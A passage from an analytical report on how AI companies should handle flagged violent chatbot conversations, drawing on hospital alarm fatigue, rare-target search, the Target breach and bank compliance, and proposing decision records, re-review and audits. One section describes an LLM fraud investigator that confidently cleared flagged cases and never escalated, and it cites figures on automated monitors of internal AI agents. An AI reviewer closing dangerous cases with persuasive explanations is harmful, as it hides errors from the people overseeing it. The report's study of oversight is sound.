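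Some correct alarms were useless too. The checkers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but only about 12 of the episodes (7%) lasted long enough to need treatment.

Computer-security teams describe something similar. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centres, the offices that monitor a company's network. Many of the alarms that staff called false were "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly detected unusual activity that had a legitimate explanation. A chatbot flag on a novelist's murder scene is also a benign trigger. The text is violent, so a classifier that was better at recognising violence would still flag it. The reviewer needs information about the user, such as months of earlier drafts.

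Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, so their study shows the conditions for fatigue but not its effects. PSNet cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to respond properly to monitor alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review published in March 2026, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, including ignored alarms, and 14 reported positive ones. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes, so a company can't use the hospital studies to calculate how many flags a reviewer can safely read in a day.

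### Repeated reminders and busy staff

Repeated alerts may contribute more to alert fatigue than total workload does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug warnings.

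Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference.

The result for repeats is weaker evidence than it looks. Repeats may lead clinicians to ignore reminders, but ignoring reminders may also cause repeats, because a clinician who ignores one will often see it again at the patient's next visit. The researchers also didn't judge whether each reminder deserved a response.

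Ancker and colleagues tested separately whether people tire of an alert as it becomes familiar. They followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. But in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. But neither days worked nor yearly visits measures how rushed somebody is when an alert appears. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (February 2026), hospital staff mentioned both time pressure and poor timing. They quickly dismissed reminders that appeared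 as they opened a patient's chart with a different task in mind.

An AI company can avoid some of these problems because its reviewers work through a queue, so an alert need not interrupt another task. It can also combine repeated flags on one account into a single case. It should still show the reviewer every earlier flag and what has changed since, or it will lose information, as U.S. Bank did when it suppressed new alerts on an account for 90 days.

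### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to find target objects in simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers found about 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 70% when 1% of the images did, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

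Wolfe and two other researchers later found the same effect in breast-cancer screening. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Much more data comes from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

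| Task | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated baggage (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7%, in half of images | 30%, in 1% of images |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12%, in a test with many cancers | 30%, in normal clinical work |
| Luggage game (Association for Psychological Science) | 8%, above 1% | 73%, below 0.15% |

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were as affected as novices. Effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, a sign of publication bias, so the average effect is probably overstated.

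Some researchers doubt that rarity itself is so harmful. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too fast. Participants missed far fewer targets when they could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people still missed many rare targets in more complex baggage images, even when they could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A company could cheaply address both explanations by letting reviewers reopen a case they have just closed and giving them regular breaks.

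Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report a target if they learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers at an AI company seldom learn whether a closed case was dangerous, so they may be less affected than volunteers in a laboratory.

Without feedback, though, people can become more suspicious as threats become rarer. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed volunteers faces that ranged from very threatening to harmless. When threatening faces became less common, the volunteers started to call milder faces threatening. Reviewers who rarely see a real threat could therefore become too suspicious or not suspicious enough, and a company would have to test them to find out which.

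None of these experiments involved reading conversations, and a reviewer who receives a highlighted passage does not have to search for it. But people are also reluctant to report rare things when they match faces or identify cancer cells, which are closer to a reviewer's task. In the first section's example of an invented chatbot, fewer than one flag in 1,000 was real, and reviewers were assumed to escalate about 7 of the 9 real cases. If they did as badly as the game players with the rarest items, they would escalate 2 or 3.

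### Target's unheeded malware alerts

In late 2013 hackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. They entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then put software on the tills that copied customers' cards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that Target's security tools had detected the attack while there was still time to stop it.

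Target had recently installed software from the security company FireEye to detect malicious programs, and staff in Bangalore, India, watched its alerts around the clock. On 30 November the hackers uploaded the program they would use to send the card numbers out of the network, and FireEye's software raised an alert. The Bangalore team saw it and informed Target's security centre in Minneapolis. Nobody there stopped the hackers. More alerts followed on 2 December, when the hackers installed a newer version. Target's ordinary antivirus software had also detected suspicious activity on the same server.

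FireEye's software could delete such programs automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. This was defensible with a new tool, since automatic deletion can break a legitimate program, but it meant that malware would be removed only if a person acted on the alert. Target confirmed the theft only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

People often cite Target as a case of alert fatigue, and an executive at another security firm told Reuters that security teams like Target's receive too many alerts to respond to them all. But a Target spokeswoman said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, somebody read the warning and wrongly closed it, which may or may not have been due to fatigue. Target did not publish who made the decision, what they had read or how many other alerts they handled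 that day.

The Bangalore team escalated the alert as it was supposed to, but it apparently had no way to make the Minneapolis team respond. An AI company with reviewers in several countries could have the same problem if the reviewers who escalate a case never learn what happened to it.

### Reducing the number of alerts

In 2012, a team at Boston Medical Center found that many alarms in a heart unit needed no response because the heart rate had only briefly crossed a limit. The team cut the number of audible alarms by widening the default limits and silencing some low-level alarms. It also raised others to the most urgent level, so that a nurse had to attend to them every time. Nurses could adjust the limits for individual patients.

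Audible alarms fell by 89%, from almost 90,000 a week to about 10,000. Whalen and colleagues reported in a nursing journal in 2014 that there was no harm from missed heart events. Medical emergencies on the unit also fell by half. This was a before-and-after comparison in one unit, so other changes may explain part of the improvement, but the fall in alarms is too large to be a coincidence.

Removing alerts would be riskier at an AI company. If a hospital removes an alarm that matters, staff usually see the patient get worse within hours. If an AI company stops flagging some kind of violent conversation, it may never learn of a resulting attack, so it would have to keep reading a sample of the conversations it no longer flags. U.S. Bank sampled the alerts it had suppressed but stopped after finding that they often deserved a report, whereas Boston had removed alarms that staff found useless.

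Wachter proposes deleting any alert that everybody clicks past, since an unnecessary alert makes people less likely to read the next one. This would work well for plainly irrelevant reminders, but at UCSF people also clicked past the overdose warning that mattered, so clicks alone can't show that an alert is worthless. An AI company would need to check some closed flags before deciding that the rule behind them is useless.

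PSNet lists gentler options, such as interrupting staff only for the most severe alerts, and notes that experts have not agreed on the best one. It also reports that software makers hesitate to remove alerts because a patient harmed without a warning might sue. AI companies have a similar reason to keep weak flags, because plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over a missed referral. Aviation has gone further than medicine in limiting alerts. According to passages on Isegoria, cockpit designers rank warnings by urgency and work hard to avoid false ones, and well under 10% of flights have any alert.

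### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports compensate for the rarity of real threats by adding artificial ones. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take extra training.

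*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Half the students also saw 50 extra displays with a T, scattered among the others, and the rest saw a single block of 50 extra displays, half with a T. Both groups found more real targets than they did without the extra displays, and rarely reported a T that wasn't there.

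The later experiments limit how far a company could rely on this. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested they had learned to look towards shapes like the planted ones. The benefit seemed to come mainly from making targets feel more common, and less from the feedback.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In the laboratory experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people detected no more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, also in the laboratory, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also produced more false alarms. In 2015 undercover testers got banned items past American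 airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the country already used projected threats. This is only a loose test of projected threats, because some testers carried the items on their bodies, where a projected image in a bag can't help.

Seeded test cases for chatbot reviewers would need to resemble what dangerous users write. If a company planted only explicit threats, reviewers might get better at spotting those but not the indirect statements that Fein and Vossekuil found were more typical of attackers. The company could base its test cases on real files from users who later turned violent, but it would have few such files, and reviewers might recognise the famous ones.

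The number of seeded cases matters too. In Becker's first experiment, scattered extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the invented chatbot's queue of 10,009 flags, the company would have to add about 3,300 artificial conversations, giving reviewers a third more to read. Adding about 90 would raise the share to 1%, but none of the experiments discussed here shows whether so small an increase would help. The company would also need to reveal that a case was seeded before anyone called the police about it. Seeding can also measure how many dangerous cases reviewers catch, which would require far fewer seeded cases.

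### AI systems as first reviewers

A language model can read all 10,009 flags without getting bored or running out of time. If it passed on only the most worrying cases, human reviewers would have fewer to read, and a larger share would be real. Both changes should reduce the problems described above if the model chooses those cases well.

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested an AI investigator on 60 simulated money transfers that were hard for a simpler classifier to judge. Half of the transfers were fraudulent. The investigator, built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the transaction, the accounts' links to others, the classifier's score and similar past cases. It then chose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and wrote its reasons.

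The AI investigator judged 39 cases correctly, while calling a case fraud whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 gave 43 correct answers. The two disagreed on eight cases, and the investigator was wrong in six of them. The extra evidence brought no visible improvement, but with so few disagreements this split could easily arise by chance, so the test doesn't prove that the investigator was worse. Llama 3.3 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

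The pattern of the errors is more worrying than the score. In all eight disagreements, the classifier pointed to fraud and the investigator cleared the transaction, giving coherent reasons each time. The investigator never used the option to escalate. An AI reviewer with that habit at a chatbot company would make its mistakes in closed cases, which people are least likely to check, and would leave a persuasive explanation in each file. The habit would also affect every case the model read, not just one human reviewer's share.

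Sharma also tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the investigator contradicted a confident classifier score. It picked out two cases, and the investigator was wrong in both. Sharma designed the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test, but checking where two systems disagree is an easy way to choose which closures a person should read.

People may also trust an AI reviewer too much. Wachter's book describes a simulator study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, in which 21 experienced pilots saw a warning light for an engine fire while other instruments suggested a false alarm. All 21 shut down the healthy engine, and two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that had never appeared. A reviewer who first reads an AI summary calling a conversation fiction could make the opposite mistake and overlook signs of danger. Reading the conversation and recording a first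 judgement before seeing the summary would be safer.

Labs already rely on AI reviewers to monitor the AI agents that write code and run experiments inside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles the companies' figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week. Other software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the records. At OpenAI, between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 records of internal coding work went to further review.

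These figures cover the companies' internal agents, not their customers, and neither company has published equivalent figures for flagged conversations. Customer flags may well get more human attention, since a referral affects a real person. But if people read customer flags at the rate Anthropic reports for its agents, they would read about five of the invented chatbot's 10,009. Even if all five identified dangerous users, only software would assess the other four dangerous users.

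## How to structure and record the decision

Whether a person or a language model reads a flag first, the company has to choose who makes the final decision, what test to apply and what to record. The institutions in the earlier sections made different choices, and the table compares five of these institutions.

| Case | Who decides | Threshold | Record when nothing is done | Who looks again | Does the decider learn the outcome? |
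|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Disputed | Credible and imminent risk | Not public | Nobody, as far as is known | Only after the attack |
| Meta's cross-check | Several reviewers in turn, any of whom can clear a post | A breach of content rules | Whether reviewers disagreed, but not who was right | The Oversight Board, in selected cases | Sometimes, through appeals |
| FBI tip line, January 2018 | An operator, after consulting a supervisor | In practice, a direct threat | No note of the discussion | Nobody; the FBI re-read only cases it had opened | Only after the attack |
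| US banks | One person or a committee, after an investigator's recommendation | Reason to suspect a crime | Optional since October 2025 | Independent testers and federal examiners | Seldom |
| Target, 2013 | Security staff in Minneapolis | Whether the activity needed immediate follow-up | Not public | Nobody, as far as is known | Only after the theft |

Banks do best because someone other than the decider regularly reads some of the closures. The last column is poor almost everywhere. Deciders mostly learn of a wrong closure through a disaster, so a company that wants to know sooner has to look for wrong closures.

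Lowering the threshold would fix only part of the problem, because failures have occurred under both low and high thresholds. U.S. Bank missed thousands of reports under a low threshold because nobody read the alerts, and OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge case under a high one after about a dozen people had discussed it.

None of these institutions tested one arrangement against another, and most of the cases are known because they went wrong, so they are better evidence of how a process can fail than of whether a particular remedy works. The structure proposed here has five elements, each with a drawback.

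### Separate answers on the rule and the danger

According to O'Leary, OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 already considered whether an account had broken the rules separately from whether to refer it, but they had no next step for a danger that was not imminent. Reviewers need a middle option, "worrying but not imminent", and anyone who chooses it should have to set a follow-up task and a date, such as reading the account's new messages in a week or asking a threat-assessment specialist for an opinion.

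An AI company should also decide whether to ban a user separately from whether the user is dangerous. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open, and an AI company may also learn more by delaying a ban, though the chatbot might help the user plan in the meantime. A user who asks for help with a weapon should lose access at once, but if a user only broods, keeping the account open and having staff check it from time to time may be safer than a ban.

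The middle answer reduces users' privacy somewhat, so every follow-up needs an end date. If the first section's invented chatbot produces its 10,009 flags in one week, reviewers escalate about 107 cases that week. If 20 of those cases get the middle answer each week and staff follow each user for four weeks, the company will be watching 80 people at any time, nearly all of them harmless.

### One accountable decider

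Outsiders still can't tell who made the decision in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to OPB, the lawsuits that survivors filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and lobbying, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

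Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. Kwon's statement does not identify who made the decision.

A company can avoid this kind of dispute by naming one person on each shift to decide whether to refer a case. That person should have no responsibility for the company's reputation, revenue or lobbying, whoever is right about Lehane. Lawyers and press officers may advise, but the record should include their advice along with everyone else's. Banks may use a committee instead, which brings in more views. But if nobody signs the decision, each member can later believe that somebody else made it.

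One person should also be enough to make a referral. Meta's cross-check strongly favored doing nothing, because any one reviewer could clear a post. A company could favor referral instead by requiring two people to agree on every closure. Suppose each person independently closes 20% of real cases and refers 5% of harmless ones by mistake. Of the 7 real and 100 harmless cases that reviewers escalate in the example, a single decider would refer between 5 and 6 real cases and 5 harmless ones. Requiring two people to agree on each closure would raise that to nearly 7 real cases and about 10 harmless ones. Each week, the company would catch about one more dangerous person, and police would visit about five more harmless people.

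That trade is worthwhile if the visits are conversations, but not if they are armed. A sensible compromise is to require a second person to agree only when a reviewer has recommended a referral and the decider wants to close the case.

A named decider has to be available at all hours, including at night. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. Deciders who fear personal blame may refer every case, much as banks file reports defensively. The company can reduce this fear by judging deciders the way the FFIEC tells examiners to judge banks, on whether they followed a sound process rather than on what the customer turned out to have done.

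### A route past the manager

U.S. Bank employees who were worried about the caps could only warn the managers who wanted the caps. OpenAI has not described any way for the employees who wanted to call the police to challenge the company's refusal. Their disagreement became public only after the attack.

A reviewer who has recommended a referral should be able to send the case to a second decider without the manager's consent. The second decider should work outside the manager's line of command and preferably outside the company, for example as a threat-assessment specialist on contract, and would make a final decision within four hours. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at companies' safety systems are the people who make money from them. The company would still pay a contractor, but a contractor has less to lose from an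 embarrassing referral than an executive does.

Reviewers who think a referral is a mistake should be able to use the same route, because an unnecessary police visit can do serious harm. But when the danger seems imminent, the company should make the referral without waiting for the answer.

The route also has drawbacks. Another stranger reads the conversation, the specialist expects a fee, and some reviewers will contest every case they lose. The company can track how often people use the route. If the second decider almost always sides with the manager, either the reviewers are overusing the route or the specialist is not independent. A year without any use could mean that everybody agrees or that reviewers are afraid to disagree.

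### Time limits from the moment of the flag

An AI company could adopt the FBI's 24-hour limit for flags that suggest danger to a person, give those flags a first reading within an hour, and allow a week for other flags. Under the 24-hour limit, Anthropic's call to the San Francisco police about the threat to its chief executive would have been more than two days late.

The deadline for a decision should run from when the software raises the flag. A bank's 30 days begin only after someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, so an unopened alert can wait with no fixed deadline. For the same reason, staff should count a flag that nobody has reviewed as overdue, not closed. OpenAI's reviewers can "deprioritize" a case, and the company's account of the process gives no deadline for returning to it.

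Deadlines can make people careless. Staff on the FBI's tip line concentrated on finishing each call quickly, and they handled the January caller's tip poorly as a result. A decider should therefore be able to extend a deadline by writing down why, and managers should not rank reviewers by speed. A one-hour limit also requires reviewers to be on duty overnight, which a small company may not be able to afford. It could share an overnight team with other companies, though more people would then have access to users' conversations.

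### A sample of closures for re-review

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI has published no equivalent check on cases its reviewers dismiss. After Tumbler Ridge, the company promised to assess the thresholds of its detection software periodically. Those assessments could reveal cases the software misses, but not cases reviewers wrongly dismiss.

Each week, a second reviewer should re-read a random 5% of closures without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include cases closed at triage, because the FBI's national re-review could never have found a dropped call like the one about Nikolas Cruz. Staff can also pick out suspicious closures, such as those with a high software score and a short explanation from the reviewer, but they should report these separately. Because the FBI let managers choose which cases to check, it never learned how far to trust its field offices.

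This 5% sample will not find many attackers. In the example, reviewers wrongly close about two real cases a week, or 104 a year. The sample would include about five of them, and the second reviewer would still have to recognise them. Re-review is better at finding bad habits, such as the "jewels" shortcut at TD Bank, because a habit affects many files.

When a second reviewer finds a mistake, one named person should have to correct it by a set date. Without such a rule, FBI field offices neglected many of their deficient cases for 18 months.

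### The decision record, field by field

The table shows a record for an escalated case, filled in with an invented example. Over three evenings, a user writes a story about a man who attacks the housing office that evicted him. On the third evening, the story switches to first person, and the user asks what time a real housing office closes.

| Field | What staff enter | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
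| Flag and model version | Category, score, cut-off, and the versions of the detector and the chatbot | Violence; score 0.83, cut-off 0.80; detector version 12, chatbot version 7 |
| Material seen | The messages each person opened, from both the user and the chatbot, and what they knew about the user | Reviewer A read the three evenings' chats. Reviewer B also read two older stories. Stated age 34, location Leeds |
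| Criteria applied | The dated version of the rules, with an answer to each question | Rules of 1 February. Rule broken: no. Credible: can't tell. Imminent: no sign |
| Options considered | Every step that staff weighed, including those they rejected | Close; pause the account; ban; refer; read new messages in a week |
| Recommendations and dissent | Each person's view, entered before the decision | A: refer, because of the switch to "I" and the question about a real office. B: follow up, because the user has finished two crime stories before |
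| Decider | Name, role and everyone consulted | The duty lead, by name, who consulted a forensic psychologist. No executive saw the case |
| Time | Flag, first reading, escalation, decision and any challenge | Tuesday 10 March: flag 21:14, read 21:50, escalated 22:05. Wednesday: decided 10:30; A's challenge rejected 13:15 |
| Reason | Two or three sentences, with the facts that would change the decision | No referral; read new messages on 18 March. No weapon, date or named person. Refer if the user mentions any of these or goes to the office |
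| Later outcome | Dated entries after the decision | 18 March: no new violent messages. 9 June: no further flags |

The duty lead may have been wrong, and a reviewer can't determine that from the record. But if the user writes in April that he has been to the housing office, the next reviewer will see that the duty lead had listed such a visit as a reason to refer. A file that read only "fiction, no action" could make the new message look less alarming, much as the closed Mississippi case apparently reassured the FBI's tip-line staff.

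Staff need the flag's category and score to avoid disputes like the one over the word "planning" in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. They also need the version numbers of the detector and cut-off, because a company may change either several times a year. Without them, nobody can compare a decision made in March with one made in September.

The entry on what reviewers saw also has to list what they left unread. If Reviewer A never opened the older stories, A and Reviewer B may disagree because they saw different evidence, not because they judged it differently, and the duty lead can resolve the disagreement by asking A to read them. Keeping the chatbot's replies would also answer the complaint of the Brazilian farmer's lawyer, who argues that investigators received only what the farmer had typed.

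Listing the options makes staff consider the steps between doing nothing and calling the police, and there are now more of these steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is working on alerts that would tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. Staff who had to list this option would have to explain why involving a parent was not enough, or why nobody tried it.

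The outcome will be the hardest field to complete. Police may refuse to tell a company what they found, and if nobody made a referral, there is no officer to ask. On fixed dates, the company can still check its own systems for new flags and attempts to return after a ban, and search news reports of violence for the user's name. Such checks might have found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account before the attack, but only if the software could link it to the first.

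Software can fill in the flag, the versions, the times and the messages opened, so reviewers only have to type their judgements. One sentence of explanation is enough for a case closed at triage. After the decider signs, staff should be able to add dated entries but not change old ones, because notes rewritten after an attack are worth very little.

### Staffing

All the figures in this table are invented. They are based on 10,000 flags a week, six minutes of review per flag, and a 40-hour work week.

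| Task | Cases a week | Minutes each | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading of flags | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Re-review of closures | 495 | 20 | 165 | about 4 |
| One-sentence reasons for closures | 9,900 | 0.5 | 82.5 | about 2 |
| Investigation and full record of escalated cases | 107 | 120 | 214 | about 5 |

The 495 cases are 5% of the 9,900 closures. Re-review takes longer per case than the first reading because the second reviewer reads the whole conversation and writes an independent judgement before seeing the original. Any company that reviews flags properly would need the first readings and the investigations anyway, so the re-reviews and written reasons add only about six people, or a fifth, to a team of about 30.

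The total depends mostly on how long the first reading takes. If it took ten minutes per flag, that task alone would need about 42 reviewers. Few people can read violent conversations for 40 hours a week. At 30 hours a week, the whole team in the table would grow from about 37 people to about 49.

A company with a product the size of ChatGPT might have 80 times as many flags and would need 2,000 people for the first reading, so it would probably have a language model close most of the flags. The re-review team would not need to be 80 times larger, because the accuracy of an estimate from a random sample depends mainly on the sample's size. If re-reviewers found no mistakes in 495 closures, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.6%, whether the company had closed 9,900 cases or 800,000. Re-review is therefore relatively cheapest for companies that rely most on AI reviewers, as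 long as people do the second reading.

If there are more flags than staff can review, managers will be tempted to cap them, as U.S. Bank did. Sometimes a company has to raise the cut-off. It should then record who approved the change and why, and have someone read a sample of the conversations it no longer flags.

### Would records create legal liability?

A lawyer might advise a company to write down as little as possible, because a full record could leave it worse off than no record. If a reviewer recommends a referral, a manager refuses and the user then kills someone, lawyers for the victim's family can demand the file and show it to a jury. US law makes this worse because it protects banks and online services that report in good faith but gives no equivalent protection to a careful decision not to report.

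Keeping no notes protects a lab much less than it seems to. In early December 2026 a judge in California ordered that the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep them confidential and removed most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A jury may therefore see what the user wrote whether or not anyone recorded a decision about it. Employees can also testify, and US courts can punish a company that destroys relevant records once it expects a lawsuit.

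A record can also help the defence. The September complaints allege that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation", according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI's best answer would be notes from June 2025 showing that it weighed the risk and why it decided as it did. A list of everyone who saw the case would support Kwon's denial about Lehane. Without these records, the court will have to rely on what people remember, or claim to remember, about a decision that has since become notorious.

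The objection still holds for companies that decide badly. Their records will hurt them, which victims would see as a reason to keep records. But these companies may respond by keeping fewer records or reading fewer conversations, since a company that did not read them can more easily argue that it did not know about the misuse.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring records and limiting how plaintiffs can use some of them. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a model. It keeps most of the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient-safety organisations out of court, while patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar law for AI companies would keep the original decision record available to plaintiffs but protect the later re-review, so that staff could say that closing a case was a mistake without creating evidence for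 a lawsuit. Victims would lose some evidence, and a company might try to put damaging material into the protected file.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would also cover chatbots and may soon take part of the choice away from companies. It would make operators keep records of their compliance and submit a digital safety plan to a new commission, according to BLG (2026), a Canadian law firm. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would also issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP about content that may signal a deadly or seriously harmful act. It is unclear whether "compliance" would include a decision not to notify. If it did not, a company could satisfy the bill without recording the decisions that matter most.

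### Storing sensitive conversations

In the invented example, the company would close more than 500,000 flags a year, nearly all of them about harmless people. Their conversations may describe suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual fantasies. A thief could steal the files, and police or a litigant could demand them. The California order shows that a court may open such material to the public. That order concerned a user who had killed eight people, but a divorce lawyer might also want to know whether a spouse's account had ever triggered a violence flag.

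The company can limit the harm by keeping less about minor cases. For a case closed at triage, it could store the flagged passage, the reason for closing it and an account number, and keep the user's name in a separate system. For an escalated case, it would need to keep everything the reviewers read, because a link to a conversation is useless once the user has deleted it. Staff should have to give a reason each time they open an old file, and the company should not use the files for training or advertising.

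How long to keep the records is a harder choice. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so a company that deleted its files after 90 days would have had nothing left to examine. Companies must preserve reported child abuse material for a year, and banks keep their reports for five years. Under Bill C-34, services would have to preserve content that incites violence or terrorism for a year after removing it, according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. Keeping triage closures for one year and escalated cases for two would be a reasonable start, although nobody knows how many attacks happen later than that. The privacy policy should state these periods and that the company keeps flags it has closed.

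### Criteria and judgement

Experienced reviewers may object that no list of questions can capture what makes a person dangerous. Attackers seldom threaten their targets directly, and a reviewer filling in a form may stop noticing anything it leaves out. OpenAI has already had to make its criteria more flexible, and the FFIEC treats a bank's decision to file a suspicious activity report as a matter of judgement.

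The proposed record has a fixed set of questions, but reviewers and deciders use their own judgment in answering them. Reviewers can write "can't tell", as the duty lead did in the invented case, and deciders can refer a user who meets none of the criteria as long as they record the reason. The company should count these exceptions. If deciders repeatedly make them for the same kind of case, the criteria are probably wrong.

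Leaving everything to judgement does not prevent fixed rules, either. TD Bank's investigators made up the "jewels" rule themselves, and it was cruder than a committee would have approved. An unwritten rule is hard to challenge because nobody has to admit to using it.

If written criteria leak, someone planning an attack could learn which words to avoid, and a hoaxer could learn which words to type into an enemy's account. A company can publish the test itself, as OpenAI has, and keep the detailed questions and examples private. Outsiders would then need another way to check that reviewers use those questions and examples.

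## What outside auditors could check at an AI lab

Outsiders can check how an AI company handles flagged users only if they can see the decisions as well as the rules. Several outsiders gained some access to AI companies in 2026, but none of these arrangements is known to have covered a broad set of individual misuse cases.

### What outsiders have seen so far

In April 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). It is unclear whether the institute has published that report. Solomon did not mention case files, which the institute would need to check whether reviewers follow the written rules.

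Weichel reported that OpenAI refused to give the British Columbia government the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats. As a result, the magazine Mother Jones seems for a time to have known more about them than the government did. The California judge's December order should now make the chats public. A lawsuit can expose a single case in great detail, including internal emails and staff testimony. But people sue over cases that ended in harm, so lawsuits show little about the thousands of ordinary closures.

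OpenAI has given its deepest access to researchers who study its models. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares those terms with what an audit of misuse decisions would need.

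| | Transluce's six-week pilot | An audit of misuse decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Selected alignment tests, transcripts from training and testing, and a handful of models | The case log, flagged conversations and decision records |
| Place | On site, with OpenAI's devices | The same, so that no conversation leaves the building |
| Further access | OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will publish the answers | The auditor chooses which files to read |
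| Staff | OpenAI approves each person | Approval on grounds of security or conflict of interest only |
| Disputes | First to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a board committee | An answer within hours if a closed case looks dangerous |
| Publication | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions | Results of every test, without names or conversations |

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von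 Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

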